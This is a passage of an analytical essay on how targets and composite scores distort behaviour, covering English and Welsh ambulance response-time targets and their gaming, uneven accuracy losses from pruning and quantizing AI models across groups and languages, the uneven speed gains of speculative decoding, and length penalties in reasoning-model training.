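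From 2002 to 2005 the government also gave each ambulance trust an annual rating of zero to three stars, a composite score with very uneven weights. The "key targets" included the eight-minute standard and a requirement to respond to 95% of category A calls within 14 or 19 minutes. A trust that reached fewer than 65% of category A calls within eight minutes got six penalty points, enough on their own for a rating of zero. The government publicly named zero-rated trusts as failing, and their chief executives risked losing their jobs. The standard for less urgent calls was in a secondary group of indicators, and trusts couldn't tell in advance how much it would affect their rating.

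Bevan and Hamblin count how many trusts met each standard, out of 32 in the first year and 31 in each later year.

| Standard | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A within 8 minutes | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| 95% of category A within 14 or 19 minutes | 19 | 24 | 22 | 21 | 25 |
| 95% of less urgent calls within 14 or 19 minutes | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7* |
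| 75% of less urgent calls within 8 minutes (never in the ratings) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*April to September 2004 only.

The last figure for less urgent calls covers only six months, so it isn't fully comparable with the others. During those months the ratings had no standard for categories B and C, and Bevan and Hamblin report that performance got worse. In the second half of the year, a new key target covered only category B, and 10 trusts reached 95% on it. Excluding the final year, the number of trusts meeting the less urgent standard still fell from 18 to 11 in two years, while the number meeting the eight-minute standard rose from 13 to 22.

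These are counts of trusts that met or missed a pass mark, so a trust that slipped from 96% to 94% looks the same as one that fell much further. The ranges give some indication of how much performance changed. The worst trust's figure on the eight-minute standard rose from 42% in 2000–01 to 68% in 2004–05. On the less urgent standard, the worst figure fell from 80% to 75% in the first four years and then to 70% in the first half of 2004–05.

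The pattern fits Holmström and Milgrom's prediction that people will put more effort into heavily rewarded tasks. But the counts don't show that faster help for one patient made another wait longer. To establish that, researchers would need to know where each vehicle was and which calls were waiting for it. A rise in demand could also have slowed the response to less urgent calls. Resources weren't fixed either, unlike in the simplest models. New managers in Essex, for example, bought vehicles and equipment, improved staffing and trained a new kind of emergency practitioner. Some of the improvement for category A could therefore have come without any loss elsewhere.

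Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland adopted the same eight-minute target without star ratings, which allows a rough comparison with England. Wales and Scotland were reaching fewer than 60% of such calls within eight minutes in the mid-2000s, and Northern Ireland reached 51% in 2005–06. After Wales missed its target, lower interim targets of 65% and then 60% were set. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that a target won't have much effect unless it threatens the reputation of those who miss it. That pressure made the English target effective, but it also gave trusts a reason to neglect what the target left out.

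### Rural patients and the backstop

Inspectors' reviews recorded an allegation that some trusts had concentrated ambulances in densely populated areas, where they could reach most calls within 8 minutes, at the expense of rural patients. Bevan and Hamblin call this a logical response to the target but doubt that its designers would have found it acceptable. They do not report how often this happened or how much longer rural patients waited.

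If 80% of a trust's category A calls come from towns and 20% from the countryside, the trust can meet the target by reaching 94% of the town calls within 8 minutes, even if it reaches none of the rural calls in that time. Moving an ambulance from a village to a town would raise the trust's figure whenever the number of town calls newly reached within 8 minutes exceeded the number of rural calls no longer reached in that time.

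The rule that 95% of category A calls must get a response within 14 or 19 minutes worked as a backstop. In the same example, at most 5% of all calls could miss the longer limit. If all of those calls were rural, they would make up a quarter of the rural total, so the other three quarters would still have to get help in time. But waits for that quarter could grow without further affecting the trust's result.

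Patients whose family doctor rang for an urgent ambulance were also at a disadvantage, because the call didn't count as category A and a trust could give it lower priority. Hospitals had a separate target to deal with patients in their emergency departments within four hours. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of meeting the target, which tied up the ambulances.

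### Altered records

The number of calls normally falls unevenly as response times get longer, with no particular change at 8 minutes. The Commission for Health Improvement, which inspected NHS services, discovered that one trust had "corrected" times longer than 8 minutes so that they appeared shorter. It then reanalysed data from every English ambulance service and concluded that about a third of trusts had made such corrections. Hamblin took part in this work.

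Some trusts' records showed a small step at 8 minutes, others a bulge, and one a large spike. This suggested that staff had moved calls from just over the limit to just under it. To test this, the analysts fitted a regression line to the number of calls recorded between 7 minutes 1 second and 8 minutes. They extended the line over the next minute to predict the number of calls there, then compared the prediction with the actual count. In most of the cases they judged significant, the actual count was outside the 95% prediction interval, the range in which it should fall 95 times in 100 if the pattern had continued.

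One set of records had spikes at every whole minute. Bevan and Hamblin attribute these to poor recording systems, because staff had entered many of the response times by hand, to the nearest minute. A trust cheating to meet the eight-minute target would have had no reason to produce a spike at, say, 5 minutes.

The Commission estimated that corrections raised a trust's result by at most 6 percentage points. Because reported performance had improved by up to 20 points since 1999, Bevan and Hamblin judge that most of the improvement was real. This compares the worst tampering with the largest gains, so it is less reassuring about a trust that had improved by only a few points.

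It also covers only one kind of manipulation. Trusts decided for themselves what counted as category A, and the share of emergency calls they put there varied fivefold. Staff at many trusts alleged that controllers put a call in category A only if they expected an ambulance to reach it in time, or reclassified it afterwards. Inspectors found hard evidence of this in one case, where the practice then stopped. Bevan and Hamblin consider the doubts about which calls counted, and about when the clock started and stopped, more serious than the altered times. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, rewriting a time is metric manipulation, which is a causal effect. It is also a cobra effect if done in response to an incentive.

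The problem continued after the Commission had exposed it. In 2006 a government audit found that six of the 31 trusts had failed to record response times accurately. Some had started the clock late, and others had changed a call's urgency afterwards to match the response time. The Commission had earlier identified the former Wiltshire trust as one of the worst offenders, yet an audit of the trust found that control room staff had changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

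Bevan and Hamblin suggest also measuring the share of cardiac arrest patients whose heartbeat returns, which is closer to the purpose of the target. If response times improved but this share did not, managers would have reason to ask how the times had improved.

### What replaced the target in England

The eight-minute limit outlasted the star ratings. From 2012 it applied to "Red" calls: cardiac arrest and other immediate threats to life (Red 1), and conditions such as stroke and heart attack (Red 2). The National Audit Office's *NHS Ambulance Services* (2017), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, says that most Red 2 patients gained no clinical benefit from a response within eight minutes. To meet the limit, services sent vehicles before they knew what was wrong, or sent several to the same patient and recalled those likely to arrive last. This made it harder to help other people.

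NHS England's *New ambulance service standards announced* (2017) describes a further problem, "hidden waits". A paramedic on a motorbike could stop the clock but couldn't take the patient to hospital. One in four patients who needed hospital treatment, more than a million a year, had to wait again for a vehicle that could take them after the service had met its target. A separate standard required such a vehicle to arrive within 19 minutes in 95% of Red cases that needed one, but only one of the ten trusts met it in 2015–16.

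About half of all emergency calls were "Green", meaning not life-threatening, and had no national target. Some of these patients, who were often frail and elderly, waited six hours or more. The National Audit Office found that trusts had met 11 of their 33 local targets for Green calls in 2015–16. But trusts were also missing the Red targets by then, so success on urgent calls can't explain the long Green waits. The auditors cite rising demand, delays at hospitals and staff shortages.

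The replacement for the eight-minute target, announced in July 2017, covers every emergency call. Call handlers get slightly longer to work out what a patient needs, and the clock stops only when the most appropriate response arrives. *Ambulance Response Programme*, published by the ambulance service for south-east England (SECAmb), gives the standard for the most serious calls as an average of 7 minutes, with at least nine in ten reached within 15. According to *What's next for England's ambulance services*, services should reach 90% of patients within two hours in one of the two least urgent categories and within three hours in the other.

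Unlike the old pass mark, an average gets worse with every extra minute of delay. But a standard that covers only the quickest 90% still gives no credit for shortening the slowest tenth of waits. The National Audit Office had proposed that trusts publish "tail breaches", cases in which an ambulance took far longer than its target. In 2015–16, services took between 23 minutes (Yorkshire) and 45 minutes (the south-west) to reach 99% of Red calls.

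The change openly accepted a slower first response for some serious conditions. AOL's *Ambulance response targets overhauled under plan to save more lives* (2017) reported that suspected heart attacks and some strokes moved from the eight-minute category to one with a typical response of 18 minutes and a limit of 40 minutes for 90% of patients. NHS England argued that sending the right vehicle mattered more than sending the nearest. It cited trials covering more than 14 million calls, in which researchers at Sheffield University had found no safety problems. For some of the affected patients, it also introduced measures of the whole journey to treatment. By 2022, 90% of eligible heart attack patients were to have a blocked artery reopened within 150 minutes of the call.

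### What replaced it in Wales

Wales kept the eight-minute target until 2025. According to Bro Radio's *Ambulance response target to be scrapped*, the Welsh service had last met it in July 2020, and in January 2025 it reached 48% of 6,073 red calls within eight minutes. The Welsh Ambulance Service's *Ambulance performance framework briefing pack* says that the red category had grown to about 15% of emergency incidents and that no clinical evidence supported the limit. The Welsh Government (2025) announced the change citing a review that found no evidence that the existing way of responding led to better outcomes.

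This need not conflict with the Scottish research, which concerned patients in cardiac arrest, because the red category had come to include many other patients. A faster response can save lives in cardiac arrest even if eight minutes is the wrong limit to apply to 15% of incidents.

The Welsh Ambulance Service's *How Our Service is Changing* describes the system that began on 1 July 2025. Cardiac and respiratory arrests form a new "purple" category, and people at high risk of either stay in the red category. The government expects ambulances to reach both groups in six to eight minutes on average, but the main measure for purple calls is the percentage of people whose heartbeat returns after a cardiac arrest. Bevan and Hamblin had recommended tracking this kind of outcome in 2009. A paramedic or nurse reviews all other calls and can send an ambulance immediately if needed. The service introduced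 the system as a 12-month pilot with an independent evaluation, and planned to consider adopting it permanently from August 2026.

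## Making models smaller and faster: uneven losses and uneven gains

Engineers compress AI models to make them faster or small enough to run on a phone. Unlike the ambulance managers, who decided where to station their vehicles, the engineers don't decide which cases will get worse. They usually compare the average accuracy of the original and compressed models on a test, and use the compressed one if the average has hardly changed. But the average can stay almost level while accuracy falls sharply for some groups of people, classes of image or languages.

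### Pruning and quantization

A neural network multiplies its inputs by a very large set of stored numbers. Engineers call these numbers weights or parameters, and "parameters" avoids confusion with the weights in a composite score.

*Pruning* sets some of the parameters to zero, so the network no longer needs to store them or multiply by them. A common method removes the parameters closest to zero, on the assumption that they contribute least. Engineers often prune in stages during training, which lets the remaining parameters adjust.

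*Quantization* keeps every parameter but stores it less precisely. In a simple version with N bits per parameter, each parameter w becomes

ŵ = s × round(w/s), where s = max|w| / (2^(N−1) − 1)

If the largest parameter is 0.7, four bits give s = 0.1. The network can store only the 15 values from −0.7 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, so 0.26 becomes 0.3. With two bits, s is 0.7 and only −0.7, 0 and 0.7 remain, so 0.26 becomes 0 and 0.36 becomes 0.7. Better methods reduce the error by using a separate s for each small group of parameters. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory needed to about a quarter, and often makes a language model faster because the processor spends less time fetching parameters from memory.

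### Behind a steady average

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, compressed an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They trained 30 copies at each level of pruning to distinguish the effect of compression from ordinary differences between training runs. For each class, they then tested whether accuracy had changed by more or less than the overall average.

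| Version | Average accuracy | Classes that changed differently from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.68% | – |
| Half of the parameters removed | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 |
| 8-bit quantization (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 |

The test has a 5% error rate, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would appear in the last column by chance even if compression affected all classes equally. Chance accounts for much of the 8-bit figure but little of the figures for heavy pruning. Some of the affected classes did better than the average and others did worse, but the typical fall was far larger than the typical rise. Small relative gains in other classes kept the average up despite large losses in a few.

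The 8-bit version kept 99.7% of the original accuracy, which would easily meet MLPerf's 99% mark for the same kind of classifier.

### Hair colour in photographs of celebrities

The foundational evidence about groups of people came a year later, in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained a network to detect blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for features such as sex and age. Removing 95% of the network's parameters lowered average accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%.

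Only 0.85% of the training photographs showed blond men, while 14% showed blond women. In the table below, a false positive is a person without blond hair the network classifies as blond, and a false negative is a blond person it classifies as not blond. The rates after pruning are calculated from the original rates and the relative increases reported in the paper.

| | Original | After pruning | Relative increase |
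|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, men | 0.93% | 1.39% | 49.5% |
| False positives, women | 4.12% | 4.38% | 6.3% |
| False negatives, men | 62.65% | 67.9% | 8.4% |
| False negatives, women | 19.09% | 26.8% | 40.3% |
| All errors, men | 2.37% | 2.95% | 24.5% |
| All errors, women | 7.15% | 8.91% | 24.7% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise the false positives, which rose by half among men and hardly at all among women. But false negatives rose much more among women, and total errors rose by almost the same proportion in both groups. The large relative increase in men's false positives also started from a very low rate. The pruned network wrongly calls about five more of every 1,000 non-blond men blond, and about three more of every 1,000 non-blond women. It misses about 77 more of every 1,000 blond women.

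The rarity of blond men also does not fully explain the false positives, because those errors affect men without blond hair, who are common in the photographs. Errors on blond men are false negatives, and the original network already missed 63% of these men. If the test photographs have the same mix as the training set, missing every blond man would lower average accuracy by less than one point, so training put little pressure on the network to classify them correctly, even before pruning.

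The differences by age are clearer. Total errors rose by 36% among people not labelled as young in CelebA and by 21% among those labelled as young. They rose by 49% for older men but only 8% for young men. Older men's false positive rate also rose from 1.1% to 2.3%. Average accuracy didn't show this difference. The researchers could measure it only because CelebA records age, though they also propose using disagreements between the original and compressed networks to find affected photographs without such labels.

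### Why a small group can lose more

*Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (Tran, Kim and colleagues, 2022) offers a mathematical explanation. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a measure of average error, and stops roughly where no small adjustment would reduce it further. At that point, a small adjustment could still reduce the error for a particular group, but it would increase the error for the others by enough to cancel the benefit.

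Suppose that one group supplies 90% of the training examples and another supplies 10%. The average is level only if the two slopes cancel once each counts in proportion to its share:

0.9 × (slope for the large group) + 0.1 × (slope for the small group) = 0

The small group's slope must therefore be nine times as steep and run in the opposite direction. Pruning then moves the parameters away from this point. If the move is small enough and lowers the large group's error by 0.01, it raises the small group's error by 0.09, and the average stays the same.

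Tran and colleagues prove a limit on the harm to any group *a*:

increase in error ≤ ‖gₐ‖ × d + ½ λₐ × d² + smaller terms

In this formula, d is the distance that pruning moves the parameters, and ‖gₐ‖, the gradient norm, is the steepness of the group's slope. The symbol λₐ, which is not the price of time, is the largest eigenvalue of the group's Hessian and measures how sharply the slope can steepen as the parameters move. It tends to be large when many of the group's cases are close calls, because a slight change in the parameters can then tip the network to the wrong answer. A network that gives two answers probabilities of 51% and 49% is much easier to tip than one that gives them 99% and 1%.

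The researchers tested this on UTKFace, a set of face photographs, with a network that sorted faces into five ethnic groups. The group labelled "White" made up 42% of the photographs and "Others" made up 7%. Under pruning, accuracy for the "White" group held steady and rose at the highest levels. The "Others" group started with lower accuracy and a steeper slope, and its accuracy fell sharply. When the researchers retrained the networks with a constraint that kept the groups' errors close together, the gaps shrank.

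The formula gives a ceiling on the harm but doesn't predict how much will occur. A steep slope can even help a group if pruning happens to move the parameters in the right direction. Removing 90% of a network also changes the parameters a lot, so the "smaller terms" may not be small. The explanation is most useful for showing that a small group is more exposed even when the pruning method doesn't refer to groups.

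### Languages at low precision

Most recent work on compression concerns language models. Languages are convenient cases to compare because researchers can give the same test in many of them. In *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, Marie and Fujita (2025) tested five models on translation between English and 55 languages, scoring the results with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality.

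One experiment tested how well Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model with eight billion parameters, translated from English before and after compression. The original model's COMET scores were 77.7 in French and 75.6 in Bengali. At four bits the scores were 77.2 and 75.1. At two bits, French fell to 73.8 and Bengali to 44.9. COMET points aren't exactly comparable across languages, but that could hardly explain why Bengali lost about 31 points and French about 4.

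Part of the reason may be the text that engineers use during compression. Many quantization methods run a small sample of text, called a calibration set, through the model to find which rounding errors matter most. The widely used method GPTQ rounds some parameters and adjusts others to compensate, so that the model's internal results on the sample change as little as possible. The sample therefore weights some languages more heavily than others, although nobody chose it for that purpose. It is usually in English, so errors that affect only Bengali count for almost nothing.

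When Marie and Fujita calibrated the two-bit model on Bengali text instead, its Bengali score rose from 44.9 to 48.0 and its French score fell from 73.8 to 73.5. The gain recovered only a tenth of the Bengali loss.

*Calibrating Beyond English* (Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett, 2026) compared eight calibration sets at four bits. It measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words or word pieces the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Calibrating in other languages usually gave lower perplexity across ten languages than calibrating in English, and mixtures of languages did best, lowering it by up to 3.52 points. But Swahili text made one combination of model and method slightly worse, and French text did the same for another.

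The benefits were much smaller when the models had to answer questions. On a multilingual knowledge test, a mixed calibration set gave 50.5% accuracy and an English one 48.9%, with a standard error of about 1.1 points on each. On a test of logical inference, the two sets gave practically equal results.

Calibration also can't be the whole cause, because Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, found uneven losses with a four-bit method that needs no calibration text. He tested small models from two open families, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, on ten-choice questions in eight languages. The larger Gemma model lost 11.4 points in Arabic, 4.3 in English and 3.9 in Hindi, while the smaller one lost 0.7 in Arabic and 4.9 in English. In Russian, the smaller Qwen model lost 16.1 points and the larger one gained 1.6.

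In these results, languages with less training data don't always lose more. Some of the low figures are also hard to interpret. Before compression, the larger Qwen model scored 3.6% in both Hindi and Yoruba, below the 10% expected from guessing, because it often failed to produce a valid answer. A score that low can't fall much further, so the measured loss will look small.

The same problem affects *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (Thomas, 2026), which reduced a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to three bits, calibrating it on English text. Perplexity rose 1.35-fold in English, 3.04-fold in Japanese and 4.37-fold in Arabic. Yet accuracy on a knowledge test fell by similar amounts in English (from 64.7% to 41.8%) and Japanese (from 52.1% to 30.7%). Guessing would score 25% on these four-choice questions, so the compressed model kept about two fifths of its lead over guessing in English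 but only about a fifth in Japanese.

Thomas then trained a small correction for each language, which the system adds to the compressed model when someone uses that language. Across the eight languages other than English, the corrections reversed an average of 64% of the rise in perplexity but only 28% of the fall in accuracy. An engineer who checked only perplexity would greatly overestimate how much accuracy the corrections had restored.

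### A contrary result

Borgersen and Goodwin (2025), in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compressed Llama 3.3 70B to about four, three and two bits, reducing it from 131 gigabytes to as little as 23. They calibrated it separately on English, Norwegian and Malayalam text and tested each version in English and Norwegian. Scores declined slightly as the number of bits fell, but the language of the calibration text made no statistically significant difference after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

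Their significance tests compared calibrating in another language with calibrating in English, but did not measure whether compression lowered scores more in Norwegian than in English. If the loss comes from something other than calibration, as in Soualhi's experiment, every version could have lost more in Norwegian without these tests showing a significant difference between versions. Each test also had 2,000 questions or points, so chance could move a score by about a percentage point. The results are good evidence against a large effect of calibration language in this model, but weaker evidence for the broader claim in the title.

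Model size and the number of bits explain much of the remaining disagreement. Marie and Fujita tested the same 70-billion-parameter model with the same family of quantization methods. The table gives the fall in COMET score for translation from English. The two-bit figures for the smaller model differ slightly from those above because this experiment used different calibration text.

| Model and precision | French | Japanese | Bengali | Zulu |
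|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, four bits | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two bits | 4.3 | 8.9 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, four bits | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, two bits | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 8.8 |

At four bits, the losses are small in every language. At two bits, the large model loses only 2 points in Bengali, while the small one loses 29. Thomas suggests that large models lose less because they have more spare capacity. But even the large model loses 8.8 points in Zulu, compared with 1.2 in French, so the choice of languages matters too. A test of English and Norwegian, which are closely related and use the same alphabet, could easily miss the loss in Zulu.

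Results at eight bits support the same explanation. *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (Hossain, Shafin and Al Mumin, 2026) tested two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on five tests in Bengali (also called Bangla). One model stayed within 0.6 points of its original score on every test, while the other lost 2.5 points on one test and less than a point on the rest. When compression does so little damage, there is little room for losses to differ between languages.

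But fewer bits don't always mean more damage. When Llama 3.1 8B translated from Bengali into English, Marie and Fujita measured a score of 72.4 for the original model, 63.9 at four bits and 72.3 at two bits. A second automatic measure showed the same reversal. They ran each test only once, and small differences in software can change the rounding, so a single surprising score deserves some caution, whether it is high or low.

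Automatic tests may also miss the harm. Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, compressed models with 8 to 103 billion parameters. With the simplest four-bit method, the largest model's automatic scores fell by an average of 0.7% in languages with the Latin alphabet and 1.9% in the others. As compression became more severe, losses followed the amount of text available in each language more closely. Scores rose in a few settings, including by an average of 1.3% for one 8-bit model.

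They also asked native-level speakers to compare answers from the largest model and a better four-bit version of it on 150 demanding prompts per language. The compressed version scored −16.6% in French and −16.0% in Japanese, although its automatic scores fell by only 0.3% and 1.7%. The human and automatic scores are in different units. A human score of −16% means that people preferred the compressed model's answer in about 42% of comparisons, where two equal models would each get 50%, not that its answers were 16% worse.

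Still, people noticed a decline that barely showed in the automatic tests, and Borgersen and Goodwin accept that human judges might have found differences they missed. But the human results don't show that some scripts are harmed more than others. The average change was −10.6% for French and Spanish and −10.3% for Japanese and Korean. With 150 prompts, chance can move the figure for one language by about 8 points, so the differences between individual languages are mostly too small to interpret. The evidence for uneven harm comes mainly from automatic tests.

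### Speculative decoding: the same answers at different speeds

Engineers can also make a language model faster without changing its answers. A language model normally produces one token (a word or piece of a word) per full pass through the network. In speculative decoding, a small "draft" model proposes the next few tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass.

Let p(x) be the probability that the large model gives token x, and let q(x) be the probability that the draft model gives it. The system keeps a proposed token if p(x) is at least as large as q(x), and otherwise keeps it with probability p(x)/q(x). When it rejects a token, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens for which p(x) exceeds q(x), with probability proportional to p(x) − q(x).

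Token x can therefore appear as an accepted proposal, with probability min(p(x), q(x)), or as a replacement, with probability max(p(x) − q(x), 0). These two probabilities add up to p(x), so in theory the output has the same quality as the large model's own in every language.

The gain in speed depends on how often the system accepts the draft. The acceptance rate is

α = Σ min(p(x), q(x))

where the sum covers all possible tokens. If the large model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the draft model gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, then α = 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8. When the draft model proposes γ tokens at a time, and each of its passes takes a fraction c of the time of a large-model pass, the expected speed-up is

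(1 − α^(γ+1)) / ((1 − α)(γc + 1))

With four proposed tokens, the formula gives these results, where any figure below 1 is a slow-down:

| Acceptance rate | Draft pass takes a tenth of the time | Draft pass takes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.40 | 1.12 |
| 0.67 | 1.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.42 |

In *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding*, Sandler, Üstün and colleagues (2025) measured acceptance rates on school mathematics problems in several languages, using a small Qwen model to draft for a larger one. They found a 13% gap between the highest and lowest rates. Japanese had the lowest acceptance rate and the lowest accuracy. They also proved that when the large model fits a language well, the acceptance rate depends almost entirely on how well the draft model fits it. Small models tend to be weakest in languages with little training data, so speakers of those languages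 tend to get the smallest gain in speed.

Paudel, Ginn and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality*, extended the test to nine languages with little available text, including Yoruba, Quechua and Amharic, and four with plenty. They had models translate from English and write short stories, then calculated the speed-up from measured acceptance rates and running times. With a pair of Qwen 3.5 models, the speed-up was barely above 1× for most of the nine languages. The other four gained substantially in translation, though the pattern for stories was less clear.

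A pair of Llama models had higher acceptance rates but a speed-up of about 1× or less, even in languages with plenty of text. The draft model was a third the size of the large one, and running it took about as much time as the accepted tokens saved, or more. Some of the slow-downs therefore had nothing to do with how well the model handled a language.

An average can also hide this kind of difference. Suppose that 95% of a service's text is in a language with an acceptance rate of 0.80 and 5% is in a language with a rate of 0.20. If a draft pass takes a tenth as long as a large-model pass, the average time per token falls by 55%, but speakers of the second language wait 12% longer than before.

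Sandler and colleagues propose retraining the draft model with extra emphasis on the languages where it differs most from the large model, which improved their measure of fairness by 12% on average. Paudel and colleagues found that training a draft model on translations raised its acceptance rate for translation in every language, but in many cases lowered it for stories. They had some success with a much simpler draft model that predicts each token from the one before it. The system rejected most of its proposals, but they took almost no time to make. If no draft model helps in a particular language, the provider can turn speculative decoding off there, which restores the original speed without changing the quality of the answers.

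## Rewarding short answers and short reasoning

Developers can also save time by getting a model to write less, but unlike speculative decoding, this changes the answers. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and much of it can be wasted. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) mentions two well-known models that generate over 10,000 tokens to answer "What is 2 + 3?"

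Many developers therefore add a length penalty to the reward they use to train such models. This makes the reward a composite score, with token count in place of time, and a training algorithm optimises it directly over hundreds of rounds.

### An easy problem and a hard one

In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, the model answers the same question several times. A program compares each final answer with the known solution and calculates a reward. The simplest version is

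reward = correctness − λ × length

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm for training reasoning models, then compares the answers to each question with one another:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

It adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

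Suppose the model answers an easy problem and a hard problem four times each. It always solves the easy one, but solves the hard one only once, after 13,000 tokens. The table gives the results for two penalties per 1,000 tokens.

| Answer | Reward, λ = 0.02 | Advantage | Reward, λ = 0.1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy problem** | | | | |
| Right, 400 tokens | 0.992 | +1.34 | 0.96 | +1.34 |
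| Right, 800 tokens | 0.984 | +0.45 | 0.92 | +0.45 |
| Right, 1,200 tokens | 0.976 | −0.45 | 0.88 | −0.45 |
| Right, 1,600 tokens | 0.968 | −1.34 | 0.84 | −1.34 |
| **Hard problem** | | | | |
| Wrong, 3,000 tokens | −0.06 | −0.36 | −0.30 | +0.90 |
| Wrong, 7,000 tokens | −0.14 | −0.57 | −0.70 | −0.30 |
| Wrong, 11,000 tokens | −0.22 | −0.78 | −1.10 | −1.51 |
| Right, 13,000 tokens | 0.74 | +1.71 | −0.30 | +0.90 |

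With the lower length penalty, training encourages only the right answer to the hard problem. With the higher one, the penalty on 10,000 extra tokens cancels the reward for being right. The right answer is exactly that much longer than the shortest wrong one, so both earn the same reward and training encourages them equally. With any higher penalty, the wrong answer would earn more. A model can also give a short wrong answer at any time, while right answers to hard problems are rare, so training can teach it to give up early. On the easy problem, the same penalty only removes unnecessary text.

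The advantages on the easy problem are the same at both values of λ. When every answer in a group is right, the rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ. The same happens when every answer is wrong. Four wrong answers of 3,000, 7,000, 11,000 and 15,000 tokens would get the same advantages as the four right answers to the easy problem. Even a tiny length penalty can therefore push the model strongly towards shorter answers on problems it can't yet solve.

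### Results with a plain charge

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a test of the simple formula on a Llama model with one billion parameters. The length penalty was heavy, since 200 tokens cancelled out the reward for a right answer and the model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school word problems, averaged 78 tokens. After 50 training steps, the average had dropped to 29 tokens and accuracy from 53.9% to 35.6%. On GSM-Hard, a more difficult test, accuracy fell from 15.3% to 8.1%. This drop was smaller in percentage points, but the model lost nearly half of its right answers, compared with a third on GSM8K and a seventh on MultiArith, the easiest of the four tests.

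A larger model lost accuracy for a much smaller reduction in tokens. *Length Value Model* (2026) compares a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained under a length penalty. On the 2025 problems from AIME, an American invitational mathematics competition, the penalised version used 15% fewer tokens and had an accuracy of 51.25%, compared with 60% for the original.

### Two penalties designed to spare hard problems

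Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, proposed the powered length penalty. A wrong answer earns nothing, whatever its length, and a right answer earns

1 + α / √length

where α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 4, a right answer earns 1.20 at 400 tokens and 1.10 at 1,600, so the extra 1,200 tokens cost 0.10. Going from 10,000 tokens to 14,400 costs less than 0.01. The penalty spares hard problems because their answers are usually long, and it never makes a wrong answer worth more than a right one.

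The researchers trained two small open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, using only questions from GSM8K. They first tried GRPO, but dividing by the standard deviation magnified small differences in length, and length came to outweigh accuracy in training. They switched to RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward and does not divide. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens in brackets. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, mostly easier than AIME's.

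| Model and penalty | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, original | 92.6% (1,629) | 92.4% (4,141) | 54.7% (12,816) |
| α = 4 | 90.1% (218) | 91.3% (1,906) | 55.7% (9,058) |
| α = 8 | 91.9% (139) | 88.5% (1,362) | 50.7% (9,618) |
| α = 10 | 87.6% (133) | 78.9% (816) | 42.3% (7,242) |
| 1.5 billion parameters, original | 76.5% (720) | 82.9% (5,446) | 27.7% (15,643) |
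| α = 2 | 86.2% (593) | 85.1% (3,606) | 33.3% (13,986) |
| α = 30 | 79.8% (205) | 74.6% (2,569) | 21.7% (12,391) |

At moderate settings the penalty works as intended. It shortened the larger model's answers by 87% on GSM8K and 29% on AIME, with little change in accuracy on AIME. After training, the model used its separate thinking stage on only 26 of the 1,319 GSM8K questions, but on all 30 AIME problems.

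Stronger penalties reduced accuracy on the harder tests first. At α = 8, the larger model lost less than a point on GSM8K and about four points on each of the other tests. At α = 30, the smaller model was still more accurate than the original on GSM8K but had lost 8 points on MATH500 and 6 on AIME. A developer who checked only GSM8K would have thought the penalty was improving the model. Pooling the three tests would barely reflect losses on AIME, which would supply 30 of the 1,849 questions. The larger model's 12-point loss on AIME at α = 10 would lower the pooled average by 0.2 points.

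Each figure is an average over three training runs, but AIME has only 30 problems, so a difference of a point or two means little. The drops at the strongest settings are much larger, and the pattern is the same on MATH500.

Xiang and colleagues measure difficulty directly in their adaptive length penalty. The model attempts each question K times during training, and the share of right answers sets the charge:

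reward = correctness − β × length × (solve rate, or 1/K if that is higher)

The length penalty applies in full to questions the model always solves, and at a quarter of its size to questions it solves a quarter of the time. In the worked example, the higher penalty on the hard problem would drop from 0.1 to 0.025 per 1,000 tokens. The right answer would then score 0.675 and the shortest wrong one −0.075, so training would clearly favour the right answer again.

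They tested the penalty on DeepScaleR, another model with 1.5 billion parameters. They didn't report GSM8K, so MATH-500 is the easiest test here.

| | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81% (2,326) | 47% (3,309) | 22% (3,906) |
| Adaptive length penalty | 80% (646) | 51% (2,107) | 24% (2,254) |

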